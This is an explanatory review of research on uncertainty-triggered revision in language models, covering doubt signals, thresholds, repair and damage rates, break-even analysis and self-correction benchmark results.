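# Does uncertainty-triggered revision improve language model answers?

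## What is uncertainty-triggered revision?

In uncertainty-triggered revision, a system measures how uncertain each of a language model's answers appears and does further work only on the uncertain ones. Suppose a user asks what year Australia's parliament moved to Canberra. The model answers 1913 and, when prompted for its confidence, reports 55%. This is below the operator's threshold of 70%, so the system withholds the answer. It might then prompt the model to review its reasoning, or run a web search and add the results to the prompt. The model gives a second answer, perhaps 1927, and a rule determines which of the two the user sees. Here the second is correct (1913 is the year the city was named). If the model had reported 80% confidence in its wrong answer, the user would have received 1913 without any revision.

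Uncertainty-triggered revision is appealing because revising every answer takes time and money and can make correct answers wrong. A system that could pick out the answers that need revision would reduce both problems. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider trend. Researchers used to measure uncertainty after the model had finished, but it now triggers self-correction, tool use and searches while the model works.

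### The four choices behind a policy

Any such policy needs a doubt signal, a threshold, an action and a rule for accepting the new answer.

The doubt signal is any number used to estimate how likely the model's first answer is to be wrong. The first answer is the one the model gives before any revision, search or check. The simplest signal is the model's stated confidence, as in the Canberra case. Other signals use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, or how often repeated samples agree.

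A signal and a threshold together make a gate, a rule that triggers a further action only when doubt passes the threshold. The same threshold can trigger that action at very different rates in different models. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) built a gate that sends doubtful questions to a document search, and tuned its threshold for each model on separate questions. The best setting for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 100%, so anything short of complete certainty triggered a search. At that setting, the gate sent 98.5% of GPT-5.5's questions to search but only 62.8% of Gemini's, because Gemini reported complete certainty far more often.

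Once uncertainty triggers an action, the model can revise its answer, try again without seeing the first attempt, retrieve documents, run a tool such as a calculator, have the answer checked, or abstain. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, combined several of these. The system answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves documents, up to three times. If confidence is still below 0.7 after that, it abstains at 0.3 or below and escalates the question at anything higher. It would retrieve documents for the Canberra question and escalate it if confidence stayed at 55%. Agents work through a task in many steps, so there is also a choice of when to intervene. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, treat whether to intervene, at which step, and by which mechanism as separate decisions.

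The acceptance rule gets the least attention of the four, but it can decide the result. Sah and colleagues let the second answer replace the first. A more cautious rule keeps the first answer unless the second pass identifies a definite error. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B with such a rule on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. The model got 533 right before the second pass and the same 533 after it. The rule kept the first answer in 1,301 cases, 432 of them by default, so the unchanged score is almost no evidence of whether the model could have corrected itself.

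### Revision with and without new information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model reconsidering its answer using only its own abilities. Intrinsic revision likewise means revision by the same model with no new information from outside it. Asking the model to reread "1913" is intrinsic, even when the model's own stated confidence determines whether it does so. A web search is not intrinsic, because it adds evidence. Neither is an outside check, which is evidence about an answer that does not come from the model's own judgment, such as a test run on a program or a proof checker's verdict.

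Some early experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated that set-up with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, and accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the labels, accuracy fell to 75.1% after one round of revision and 74.7% after two. The labels had restricted revision to wrong answers, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. Deployed systems can't use this method because the correct answers aren't available.

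Giving a model new information during revision can also make the comparison with its first answer unfair. If the model can use a search engine only when revising, any improvement may come from the search, and searching before the first answer might have worked as well. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call such a comparison unfair if it is meant to show that a model can correct its best possible first answer. Running code usually avoids this problem, because the model has to write a program before it can be run.

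### Deciding before or after the second pass

A gate uses only the first answer to determine whether the system revises. If the gate does not trigger a revision, the system saves the computation needed to generate a second answer. Zhang uses the term "acceptance policy" for a rule that chooses between the two answers after both have been generated. Such a rule has more information because it can compare the answers, but Zhang points out that it does not provide a gate's savings. One of Zhang's gates avoided 71% of the text that revising every answer would have produced, and another avoided 9%, not counting the computation used by the gate itself.

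That cost can be large. Sah and colleagues' gate retrieved 20% fewer passages than a system that always searched, but it used 28% more tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) because every question needed an extra model call to produce a provisional answer and a confidence estimate.

Published savings in computation also tend to be calculated after the experiment rather than measured during it. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) have the model revise every answer once, store both versions, and then compute which version each possible threshold would have kept. This is a sound way to compare accuracies, but the experiment itself saves no computation because the model revises every answer.

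### Four outcomes

A second pass changes accuracy only when it turns a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Among revised answers, the repair rate is the share of wrong ones that become right, and the damage rate is the share of right ones that become wrong. Zhang's counts for two Llama models, which revised every answer, show why both rates matter. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions about short passages.

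| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right stays right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right becomes wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong becomes right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong stays wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy (points) | +25.5 | −1.1 |

Both models repair 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger model changes a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still loses accuracy because 89% of its first answers were right, and 5.4% of those is more answers than 35% of its errors. The net gain depends on how many first answers were right or wrong, as well as on the two rates.

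A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Revision raised accuracy from 11.0% to 13.5%, but it also made more than three quarters of the initially correct answers wrong, so the revisions look more like new guesses than corrections. On logic puzzles where the model can check a candidate solution by substitution, revision corrected wrong answers to 17.9% of the questions and made no correct answers wrong.

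Another reason to distrust these counts is that grading software marks an answer wrong when it cannot find one in the text. A revision that only restates the same answer in a readable form therefore counts as a repair, and one that runs out of space counts as damage. In a small test on two large models, Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise by as much as 27.5 points after revision, but with no net gain among answers that were readable both before and after revision. Llama-3.1-8B's starting accuracy on school arithmetic was 17.4%, which is low enough to suspect that some of its 381 repairs only made a correct answer readable.

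### Calibration and ranking

A doubt signal can be judged separately on calibration and ranking. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are correct. Ranking concerns only whether wrong answers get more doubt than right ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher doubt score than a random right one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that the right answer in such a pair carries more confidence, so guessing scores 0.5.

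If a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong, and reports 60% confidence in each, it is perfectly calibrated. But as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) notes of the same figures, these scores cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Revising every answer below a 70% threshold would mean revising all ten, and any other threshold would select either all of them or none. If the model instead reports 95% confidence in the right answers and 90% in the wrong ones, its confidence is badly inflated, but every right answer ranks above every wrong one. A 70% threshold would then select nothing for revision, while a 92% threshold would select exactly the four errors.

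Recalibration adjusts confidence scores to better match accuracy without changing how they rank the answers, except that it may create ties. In Chhikara's illustration, answers with a reported confidence of 0.75 are right only half the time. Lowering their confidence to 0.50 puts them below a 0.7 threshold and triggers retrieval, though retrieval may not help. For one Mistral model on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, recalibration raised accuracy among the answers given from 15.9% to 45.5%. But coverage, the share of questions the system answers, fell from 99.7% to 7.3%, and correct answers as a share of all questions dropped from 15.9% to 3.3%.

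*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) regards AUROC as less useful than calibration for deployment, because a model can inflate all its confidences equally and keep the same AUROC. This inflation matters less for a gate with a threshold tuned on held-out questions than for a person reading the confidence. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the OpenAI model reported 85% confidence on average but matched the reference answer exactly 36% of the time. Across the study's three models, using this poorly calibrated confidence to choose questions for search still worked somewhat better than chance.

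Even a signal that ranks wrong answers perfectly only finds errors, and the revision must still correct them. In *Consistency Is Not Correction*, Sethi (2026) describes a limiting case in which a signal flags every wrong answer and a second pass replaces each with another wrong answer. The AUROC is 1, but accuracy does not change. Sethi's own measurements came close to this case. With a 3-billion-parameter model, a doubt signal based on rewording the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.99, but every task had the same outcome as with a single attempt, despite using more than four times as many model calls.

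### What counts as improvement

An uncertainty gate must beat several baselines before its gains can be credited to the gate itself. These include never revising, revising every answer, and revising randomly chosen answers at the same rate as the gate. The random baseline tests whether the uncertainty signal helps choose which answers to revise. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) applied this control to a confidence trigger that selected training questions. It concluded that a method has not shown its selection to be informative if it beats doing nothing but does not beat random selection.

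The fourth alternative is an equal-compute baseline, a simpler method allowed the same amount of generation. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) gives the example of a model that criticises and rewrites its answer three times. This takes seven calls, so it should be compared with a vote among seven independent attempts. For a gated policy, the total should also include the compute used to produce the doubt signal.

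Sah and colleagues ran three of these four comparisons, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with a reference. Never searching scored 0.401, always searching 0.467, a random gate 0.459 and the confidence gate 0.483. The confidence gate scored 0.082 higher than never searching, and the random gate scored 0.058 higher, which leaves 0.024 that could come from choosing which questions to search. Even that may be an overestimate, because the random gate's scores were recombined from the two ungated runs and so don't include the confidence gate's extra call. On one dataset, GPT-5.5 sent every question to search, so there was no selection, but the gated run still scored 0.015 higher than always searching.

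Zhang's results show how misleading it can be to compare revised answers only with the first answer. Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell what correlations imply about causes.

| Accuracy (%) | Never revise | Always revise | Gate | Gate minus first answer | Gate minus better ungated policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 | +26.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
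| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 | 0.0 | −27.6 |

Nearly all of the Llama gate's gain comes from revision itself, so revising every answer would achieve nearly the same gain without a gate. Comparing only the first and third columns hides this. The Qwen2.5 gate gains much less over the first answer, but all of its gain comes from selecting which answers to revise, since revising every answer makes that model worse. The Qwen3-Coder gate misses the 27.6-point gain from revising every answer, although it appears to do no harm when compared only with the first answer. Zhang treats the gate figures as exploratory because the surviving records do not establish for every model that the test questions were separate from those used to set the gate.

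Any such accuracy should be reported with the trigger rate, which is how often the method revises an answer. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model judges its own answer and retries only if it finds fault. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rated all its answers correct and never retried, so the method scored well relative to the little compute it used. Similarly, Sethi found that three policies replaced none of the 60 maths answers they were meant to check.

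## How good must the doubt signal be for revision to pay?

Suppose, for illustration, that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. When it revises, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and makes 10% of its right ones wrong. Revising every answer corrects 60 of the 200 errors but introduces 80 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 78%.

With a gate that sends 60% of the wrong answers (its hit rate) and 15% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate) to revision, the model revises 120 wrong answers and repairs 36 of them. It also revises 120 right answers and damages 12. Accuracy rises to 82.4%. A perfect gate would send all 200 wrong answers and no right ones to revision, which would raise accuracy to 86%, the most that a 30% repair rate allows.

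### The break-even condition

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the hit rate, f the false-alarm rate, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. The gain over never revising, in the form that Chen and colleagues use, is:

gain = (1 − a)·h·r − a·f·d

The first term is the share of all questions on which the gate flags a wrong answer and revision corrects it. The second is the share on which the gate flags a right answer and revision makes it wrong. In the example these are 3.6% and 1.2%, so the gain is 2.4 points. Under always-revise, h and f both equal 1.

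The gain is positive when:

h/f > a·d / ((1 − a)·r)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.33. The gate's ratio is 0.60 to 0.15, or 4, which is well above that. A gate that picks answers at random has a ratio of 1, which is too low. Revising a random 24% of answers, the same share the gate revises, would lose about half a point.

Equivalently, revision increases the number of right answers if the share of the gate's selected answers that are already right is below r/(r + d). In the example, this threshold is 75%, and half of the 240 selected answers are right.

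*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), a study of agents that check and repair their plans, applies this cut-off to single answers. It shows that another repair helps on average only while the probability that the plan is already correct is below r/(r + d). With the rates measured in the study, the cut-off was 95.4% in the most favourable setting and 28.9% in the least favourable. A plan with a 60% chance of being correct is worth repairing in the first setting but not in the second. An operator therefore can't use a confidence threshold from another system, even if both systems' confidence is well calibrated.

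A similar calculation applies to answers that are partly right. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) scores answers to financial questions by the share of required facts they state correctly, and counts how many missing facts a repair recovers and how many correct ones it loses. If a repair recovered 30% of the missing facts and lost 10% of the correct ones, it would raise the score only when the answer missed more than a quarter of the required facts. An answer with one error in ten facts would be better left as it is, even if the system had correctly detected the error.

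### Why stronger models are harder to help

In the table, the gate and the revision step are the same as before, and only the accuracy of the first answers changes. Gains and losses are in percentage points relative to never revising.

| First-answer accuracy | h/f needed to break even | Always revise | Gate (h = 0.60, f = 0.15) | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | +10.0 | +8.3 | +15.0 |
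| 80% | 1.33 | −2.0 | +2.4 | +6.0 |
| 90% | 3.00 | −6.0 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| 95% | 6.33 | −8.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

At 95% accuracy, the model makes only 50 errors in 1,000 answers. The gate flags 30 of them, and revision corrects 9. But the gate also flags 15% of the 950 correct answers, or about 142, and revision makes 14 of those wrong. At these rates, the gate breaks even at an accuracy of about 92%.

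At the low-accuracy end of the table, the gate does worse than revising everything, because it leaves 40% of the wrong answers unrevised and there are few right answers that revision could wrongly change. With these rates, the gate beats both revising everything and revising nothing only if first-answer accuracy is between about 59% and 92%.

The ratio of right to wrong answers, a/(1 − a), drives all this. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that it rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. If a model at 95% revises every answer, then even a repair rate of 100% can't make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5%. (Reitich notes that Liu and Meng derived the same boundary independently in 2026.)

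Reitich also applies this accounting to the GPT-4 result in Huang and colleagues' study, where one round of revision reduced the number of right answers from 191 to 183 out of 200. Revision must have damaged at least eight right answers, and 17 if it repaired all nine of the original errors. The published totals fit any repair rate from 0% to 100%, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-4 was bad at fixing its mistakes.

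A stronger model may also have different repair and damage rates. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the strongest model tested. The paper's hypothesis is that a strong model's remaining errors are "deeper" and so resist correction. If the repair rate halves, the ratio of hits to false alarms needed to break even doubles. But a stronger model may also be less likely to abandon right answers. At 95% accuracy, the gate in the example would break even if the damage rate fell from 10% to 6.3%. Stav and colleagues saw consistent gains from revision with Gemini Pro, a strong model, though the gains were smaller than with weaker models.

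### If doubtful answers are harder to fix

The example has so far made the strong assumption that revision works equally well on the answers the gate selects and the ones it leaves alone. But a model may be unsure because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and revision won't supply that knowledge. Revision may also easily change a right answer that the model gave hesitantly to a wrong one.

Suppose that, among the selected answers, revision repairs only 10% of the wrong ones and damages 25% of the right ones. The gate still selects 120 wrong answers and 120 right ones, so revision repairs 12 and damages 30, and accuracy falls by 1.8 points. That is worse than the half-point loss from revising the same number of answers at random, even though the gate finds errors as well as before. To break even, the gate's hit rate would have to be 10 times its false-alarm rate, instead of 4 times.

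Average rates can hide this problem. The model's overall repair and damage rates could be 30% and 10% if, among the answers the gate did not select, revision repaired 60% of the wrong ones and damaged about 7% of the right ones. An experimenter who measured only the overall rates would predict a gain of 2.4 points but get a loss of 1.8. The r and d in the formula must therefore be the rates among the answers the gate selects, as Chen and colleagues define them. Those rates can change whenever the threshold changes.

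These rates can also change with the mix of questions. Reitich tested this on arithmetic problems at five difficulty levels, where a model solved each problem again after seeing another model's worked solution. When the mix of difficulties stayed the same, rates from two samples predicted accuracy on a third to within 0.8 points on average. When the test problems all came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Estimating separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points, still more than the whole gain in the example.

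The repair and damage rates also depend on the prompt, and they tend to rise and fall together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found that prompts and examples that make a model better at fixing wrong answers can also make it more likely to change right ones, and vice versa. The best prompt for revising every answer may not be the best one for a gate. If a more critical prompt raised the repair rate from 30% to 45% and the damage rate from 10% to 20%, revising everything would lose 7 points instead of 2, but the gate's gain would rise from 2.4 points to 3.0, because the gate keeps most right answers from being revised.

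Sampling error also makes small gains hard to measure. A gain of 2.4 points on 1,000 questions, from 36 repaired answers and 12 damaged ones, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 3.8 points. At the same rates on 200 questions, the interval would include zero.

### Revising more than once

If one revision helps, it is natural to try several. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what should happen when a model revises every answer repeatedly. If the repair and damage rates stay the same in each round, the accuracy after a round is:

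new accuracy = (old accuracy)·(1 − d) + (1 − old accuracy)·r

In each round of revision, a fraction 1 − d of right answers stay right, and a fraction r of wrong answers become right. The example model's accuracy starts at 80%, falls to 78%, 76.8% and 76.1%, and approaches 75%. A model with the same rates that started at 50% would rise to 60%, 66% and 69.6%, and would also approach 75%.

Over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches r/(r + d), whatever its starting value. This limit is the same 75% as before because, at that accuracy, each round repairs as many answers as it damages. Each round multiplies the gap to the limit by 1 − r − d, here 0.6, so most of the change comes early. A model that starts above the limit gets worse with every round, although Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound. They saw this decline with Llama3-8B on school maths problems when the revision prompt was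 "Are you sure?"

Tests of the theory covered eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, and used rates from one round to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When Llama3-8B's starting accuracy was artificially set at levels from 0% to 100%, accuracy converged to the same value each time.

Under the theory, if a perfect checker stops revision as soon as an answer is right, the damage rate is zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The example model would rise from 80% to 86%, 90.2% and 93.1% over three rounds. However, this assumes that the repair rate stays at 30% after the easy errors are gone. If the model could not fix half of the 200 errors, accuracy could never pass 90%. In Yang and colleagues' version of the theory for single questions, the repair rate can vary between questions, but their version for whole datasets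 uses one constant rate. They found that the rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B.

Reitich's results also suggest caution when using each step's rates to predict accuracy after several steps. In one two-step process, a model saw another model's solution, and a third model then checked the result. Rates pooled across problem types overestimated final accuracy on one type by 12 points. Using rates measured on that type alone reduced the error to under 2 points.

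A gate should raise the limit, since it protects right answers. If its hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same in every round, the limit in the example would be hr/(hr + fd), or about 92%. But the rates are unlikely to stay the same. A wrong answer that the gate misses doesn't change, so the gate will probably miss it again in the next round.

### The minimum AUROC

One doubt signal can produce many gates, because the operator can move the threshold. If no answer reaches the threshold, h = f = 0, and if every answer does, h = f = 1. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes how sweeping the threshold between these extremes traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve that AUROC summarises. A random signal gives a diagonal line when f is on the horizontal axis and h is on the vertical.

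The break-even condition is a line on the same graph that starts at the origin with slope a·d / ((1 − a)·r). A threshold improves accuracy if its point on the curve lies above this line. If the doubt scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the ROC curve starts out so steep that any AUROC above 0.5 puts part of it above the line, which seems to mean that any informative signal can improve accuracy.

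But the gain can be tiny. With an AUROC of 0.55, the best threshold for the example model at 80% accuracy revises about 5% of the answers and gains 0.03 points. Chen and colleagues therefore require a gain of at least one point and calculate the lowest AUROC that can achieve it for given values of a, r and d. They call this minimum the "calibration floor", although AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. In one of their simulated cases, 74% of the first answers were right, the repair rate was 28% and revision damaged 96% of the right answers it was applied to. Revision guided by a signal with an AUROC of 0.80 could gain only 0.26 points in that case.

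Applied to the example, their method gives a minimum AUROC of about 0.68 at 80% accuracy and about 0.98 at 95%. The jump is so large because a one-point gain requires:

h ≥ 0.01 / ((1 − a)·r) + f·a·d / ((1 − a)·r)

To raise accuracy by one point from 80%, the gate must catch a share of the errors equal to at least one sixth plus 1.33 times its false-alarm rate. At 95% accuracy, it must catch two thirds of the errors even if it never raises a false alarm, and 98% of them if its false-alarm rate is 5%. Above 96.7%, even a perfect signal can't produce a one-point gain, because there are too few errors that revision can repair.

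The gate in the example corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. This is well above the minimum at 80% accuracy but well below it at 95%, where the gate lost half a point. The loss is partly due to a threshold that no longer suits the model. A stricter threshold that revised only about 3% of the answers would turn the loss into a gain of 0.14 points, though retuning can't make up for a weak signal.

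For the small open models that Chen and colleagues tested, the minimums they could sensibly calculate ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. In other cases, the repair or damage rate was too close to zero for the method to work. Twice it returned a minimum of about 0.002, which any signal would meet, but neither case showed a reliable one-point gain when they resampled the actual results.

There are two other reasons not to treat the minimum as a pass mark. The first is that AUROC reduces a whole curve to one number, so signals with the same AUROC can have different effects on accuracy. One signal might give its highest doubt scores to 60% of the errors, while another gives its lowest scores to 60% of the right answers. If each ranks everything else at random, both have an AUROC of 0.80. At 95% accuracy, a gate using the first signal could revise just those errors and gain 0.9 points. A gate using the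 second would lose accuracy at any threshold that triggered revision, because its ratio of hits to false alarms never exceeds 2.5, below the required 6.33.

The second reason is that the minimum is based on the gain over never revising. If the example model got only 50% of its first answers right, revising every answer would gain 10 points, so a random signal would meet the minimum just by triggering often.

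### Pricing harm and computation

Accuracy counts a repaired answer and a damaged one as equally important, and treats computation as free. Zhang gives a more general formula with a price on each. If every revision costs the same, it becomes:

value = (1 − a)·h·r − k·a·f·d − c·((1 − a)·h + a·f)

Here k is the loss from damaging a right answer divided by the benefit of repairing a wrong one, and c is the overhead of one revision divided by the same benefit. Zhang's experiments cover only the case k = 1 and c = 0.

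At 80% accuracy, the gate in the example triggers 240 revisions, which repair 36 answers and damage 12. If we ignore computation, the gate is worthwhile as long as damaging an answer does less than three times as much harm as a repair does good. If damage and repair count equally, it is worthwhile as long as the computation for each revision counts for less than a tenth of a repair. If damage counts twice as much as a repair (k = 2) and the computation for each revision counts for 0.05 of a repair (c = 0.05), the net benefit is 36 − 24 − 12 = 0. Including k and c also changes the confidence cut-off for revising a single answer from r/(r + d) to (r − c)/(r + k·d), which lowers it from 75% to 50% with these values.

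It isn't obvious that k should be above 1. If a user sees only the final answer, a wrong one is equally misleading whether the model started with it or replaced a right answer with it. A higher k makes more sense when the first answer is already in use, as with a working program that a revision might break.

Zhang's formula leaves out the computation needed to produce the doubt signal for every question. The gate in the example avoids 76% of revisions. If producing the signal takes a tenth as much computation as a revision, the gate still needs only about a third of the extra computation of always-revise. If the signal comes from sampling five more answers, each as long as a revision, the gate needs more than five times as much extra computation as always-revise.

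## What happens when a model revises every answer?

In 2023, several papers reported that language models gave better answers after criticising and rewriting their own work. Huang and colleagues reran some of these methods without using the correct answers during revision, and the gains disappeared.

They had each model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in the prompt. They ran two rounds of this on GSM8K, on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, which the models had to answer from memory). GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and the other models answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

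| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
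| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Revision never raised accuracy. Some of the losses are too small to mean much, since one question in a sample of 200 changes accuracy by half a percentage point. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved, and Llama-2 did badly on both sets. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant, so a prompt to find problems with an answer can push the model towards another option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its first answers, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

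Using the labels to stop revision at the correct answer raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to 89.7%. Almost all of this gain was possible without any reasoning, because each question has only five options. A program that picked a random untried option whenever the label showed an answer to be wrong would fix half of the errors within two rounds and reach 87.9%.

A weak first prompt can also produce a misleading gain from revision. One task in Self-Refine, an earlier method, was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly state that the passage had to include all of them, but the model had to identify any missing words in the feedback step. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of words included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, the first answers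 included 81.8% of the words, and revision reduced this to 75.1%.

### Finding errors and fixing them

Always-revise can fail because the model does not detect its errors or because it cannot correct the ones it detects. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. Human annotators marked the first mistaken step in solutions to four of the puzzle types, with almost perfect agreement, and a program did the same for most solutions to the fifth.

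Five models then had to identify the first mistaken step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct. Prompting the models to check each step separately caught more mistakes than a single prompt about the whole solution, but it also led them to report more mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because each additional check gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

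One experiment tested whether PaLM 2 could correct its own solution when given the location of the first mistake. The model rewrote that step and continued from there. A control experiment used randomly chosen locations instead.

| (%) | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, true location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
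| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

Knowing where the mistake was clearly helped, but the paper's title overstates what the models can do. Even with the exact location, PaLM 2 left between 56% and 82% of its wrong answers wrong. In four of the five tasks, rewriting a random step achieved roughly half the repair rate or more, so part of the benefit came from trying again. The damage rates also look better than they would have without the labels, which kept solutions without a mistake from being revised. Huang and colleagues criticised the same kind of help. In four of the tasks, the damage rates are also imprecise because there were only 45 right answers to damage.

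With the rates for tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate, accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed research published up to May 2024 and also concluded that the main bottleneck was generating reliable feedback. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting the same model. Many positive results relied on correct answers or weak first prompts. In studies of harmful text, for example, the first prompt often didn't tell the model to avoid writing any. This lack of fair evidence doesn't prove that intrinsic revision can't work, and they note that most of the studies used simple feedback prompts that could be improved.

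They also describe tasks that are much easier to check than to answer. If a prompt asks for politicians born in New York, the model can check each name with a separate question. If it asks for a way to make 24 from four numbers, the model can calculate the result of its formula. Intrinsic revision is more likely to work on these tasks because the model does not have to judge a whole argument at once.

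### The wording of the revision prompt

Huang and colleagues tried three feedback prompts and found that none worked consistently well. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round with a prompt to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the prompt to verify did more harm, lowering accuracy from 64.0% to 24.0%, compared with 37.5% for the prompt to report problems. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K varied less with the prompt, staying between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round with all three.

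*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) used shorter challenges. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then questioned each answer. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

| Challenge | Answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 23.5 | −7.2 |
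| "Are you sure?" | 27.3 | −8.1 |
| The user claims a PhD in linguistics and disagrees | 47.0 | −17.9 |
| The user reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 54.4 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57.3 | −22.9 |

Only the two milder challenges come close to intrinsic revision. The others assert or imply that the answer is wrong, so they give the model misleading information whenever the answer is right. But even "Are you sure?" lowered scores by 8 points.

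All ten models changed their wrong answers more often than their right ones, so they did respond to some sign of error. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points, because it started with so many more right answers than wrong ones. (Laban and colleagues left out cases where a model's first answers were little better than guesses, which makes losses easier to observe.)

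In a more controlled comparison, Zhang (2026) had eleven models revise the same first answers to BoolQ questions under five prompts. A neutral prompt asked for a quick check and told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two prompts encouraged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five prompts, but least under the neutral one. Stronger encouragement to switch increased damage more than repair. Zhang gives no confidence intervals for this comparison, so small differences between the prompts may not be real.

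### Results across 29 open models

Zhang's main experiment, the broadest test of always-revise so far, covers 29 open-weight models with up to 123 billion parameters on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause. The medians below come from Zhang's published scores for each model.

| | Models tested | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose | Median change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 |
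| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 |

Revising every answer barely changed a typical model's accuracy, but at least doubled the number of answers the model had to generate. Many of the counted rises and falls were only a few tenths of a point and could easily reverse in another run.

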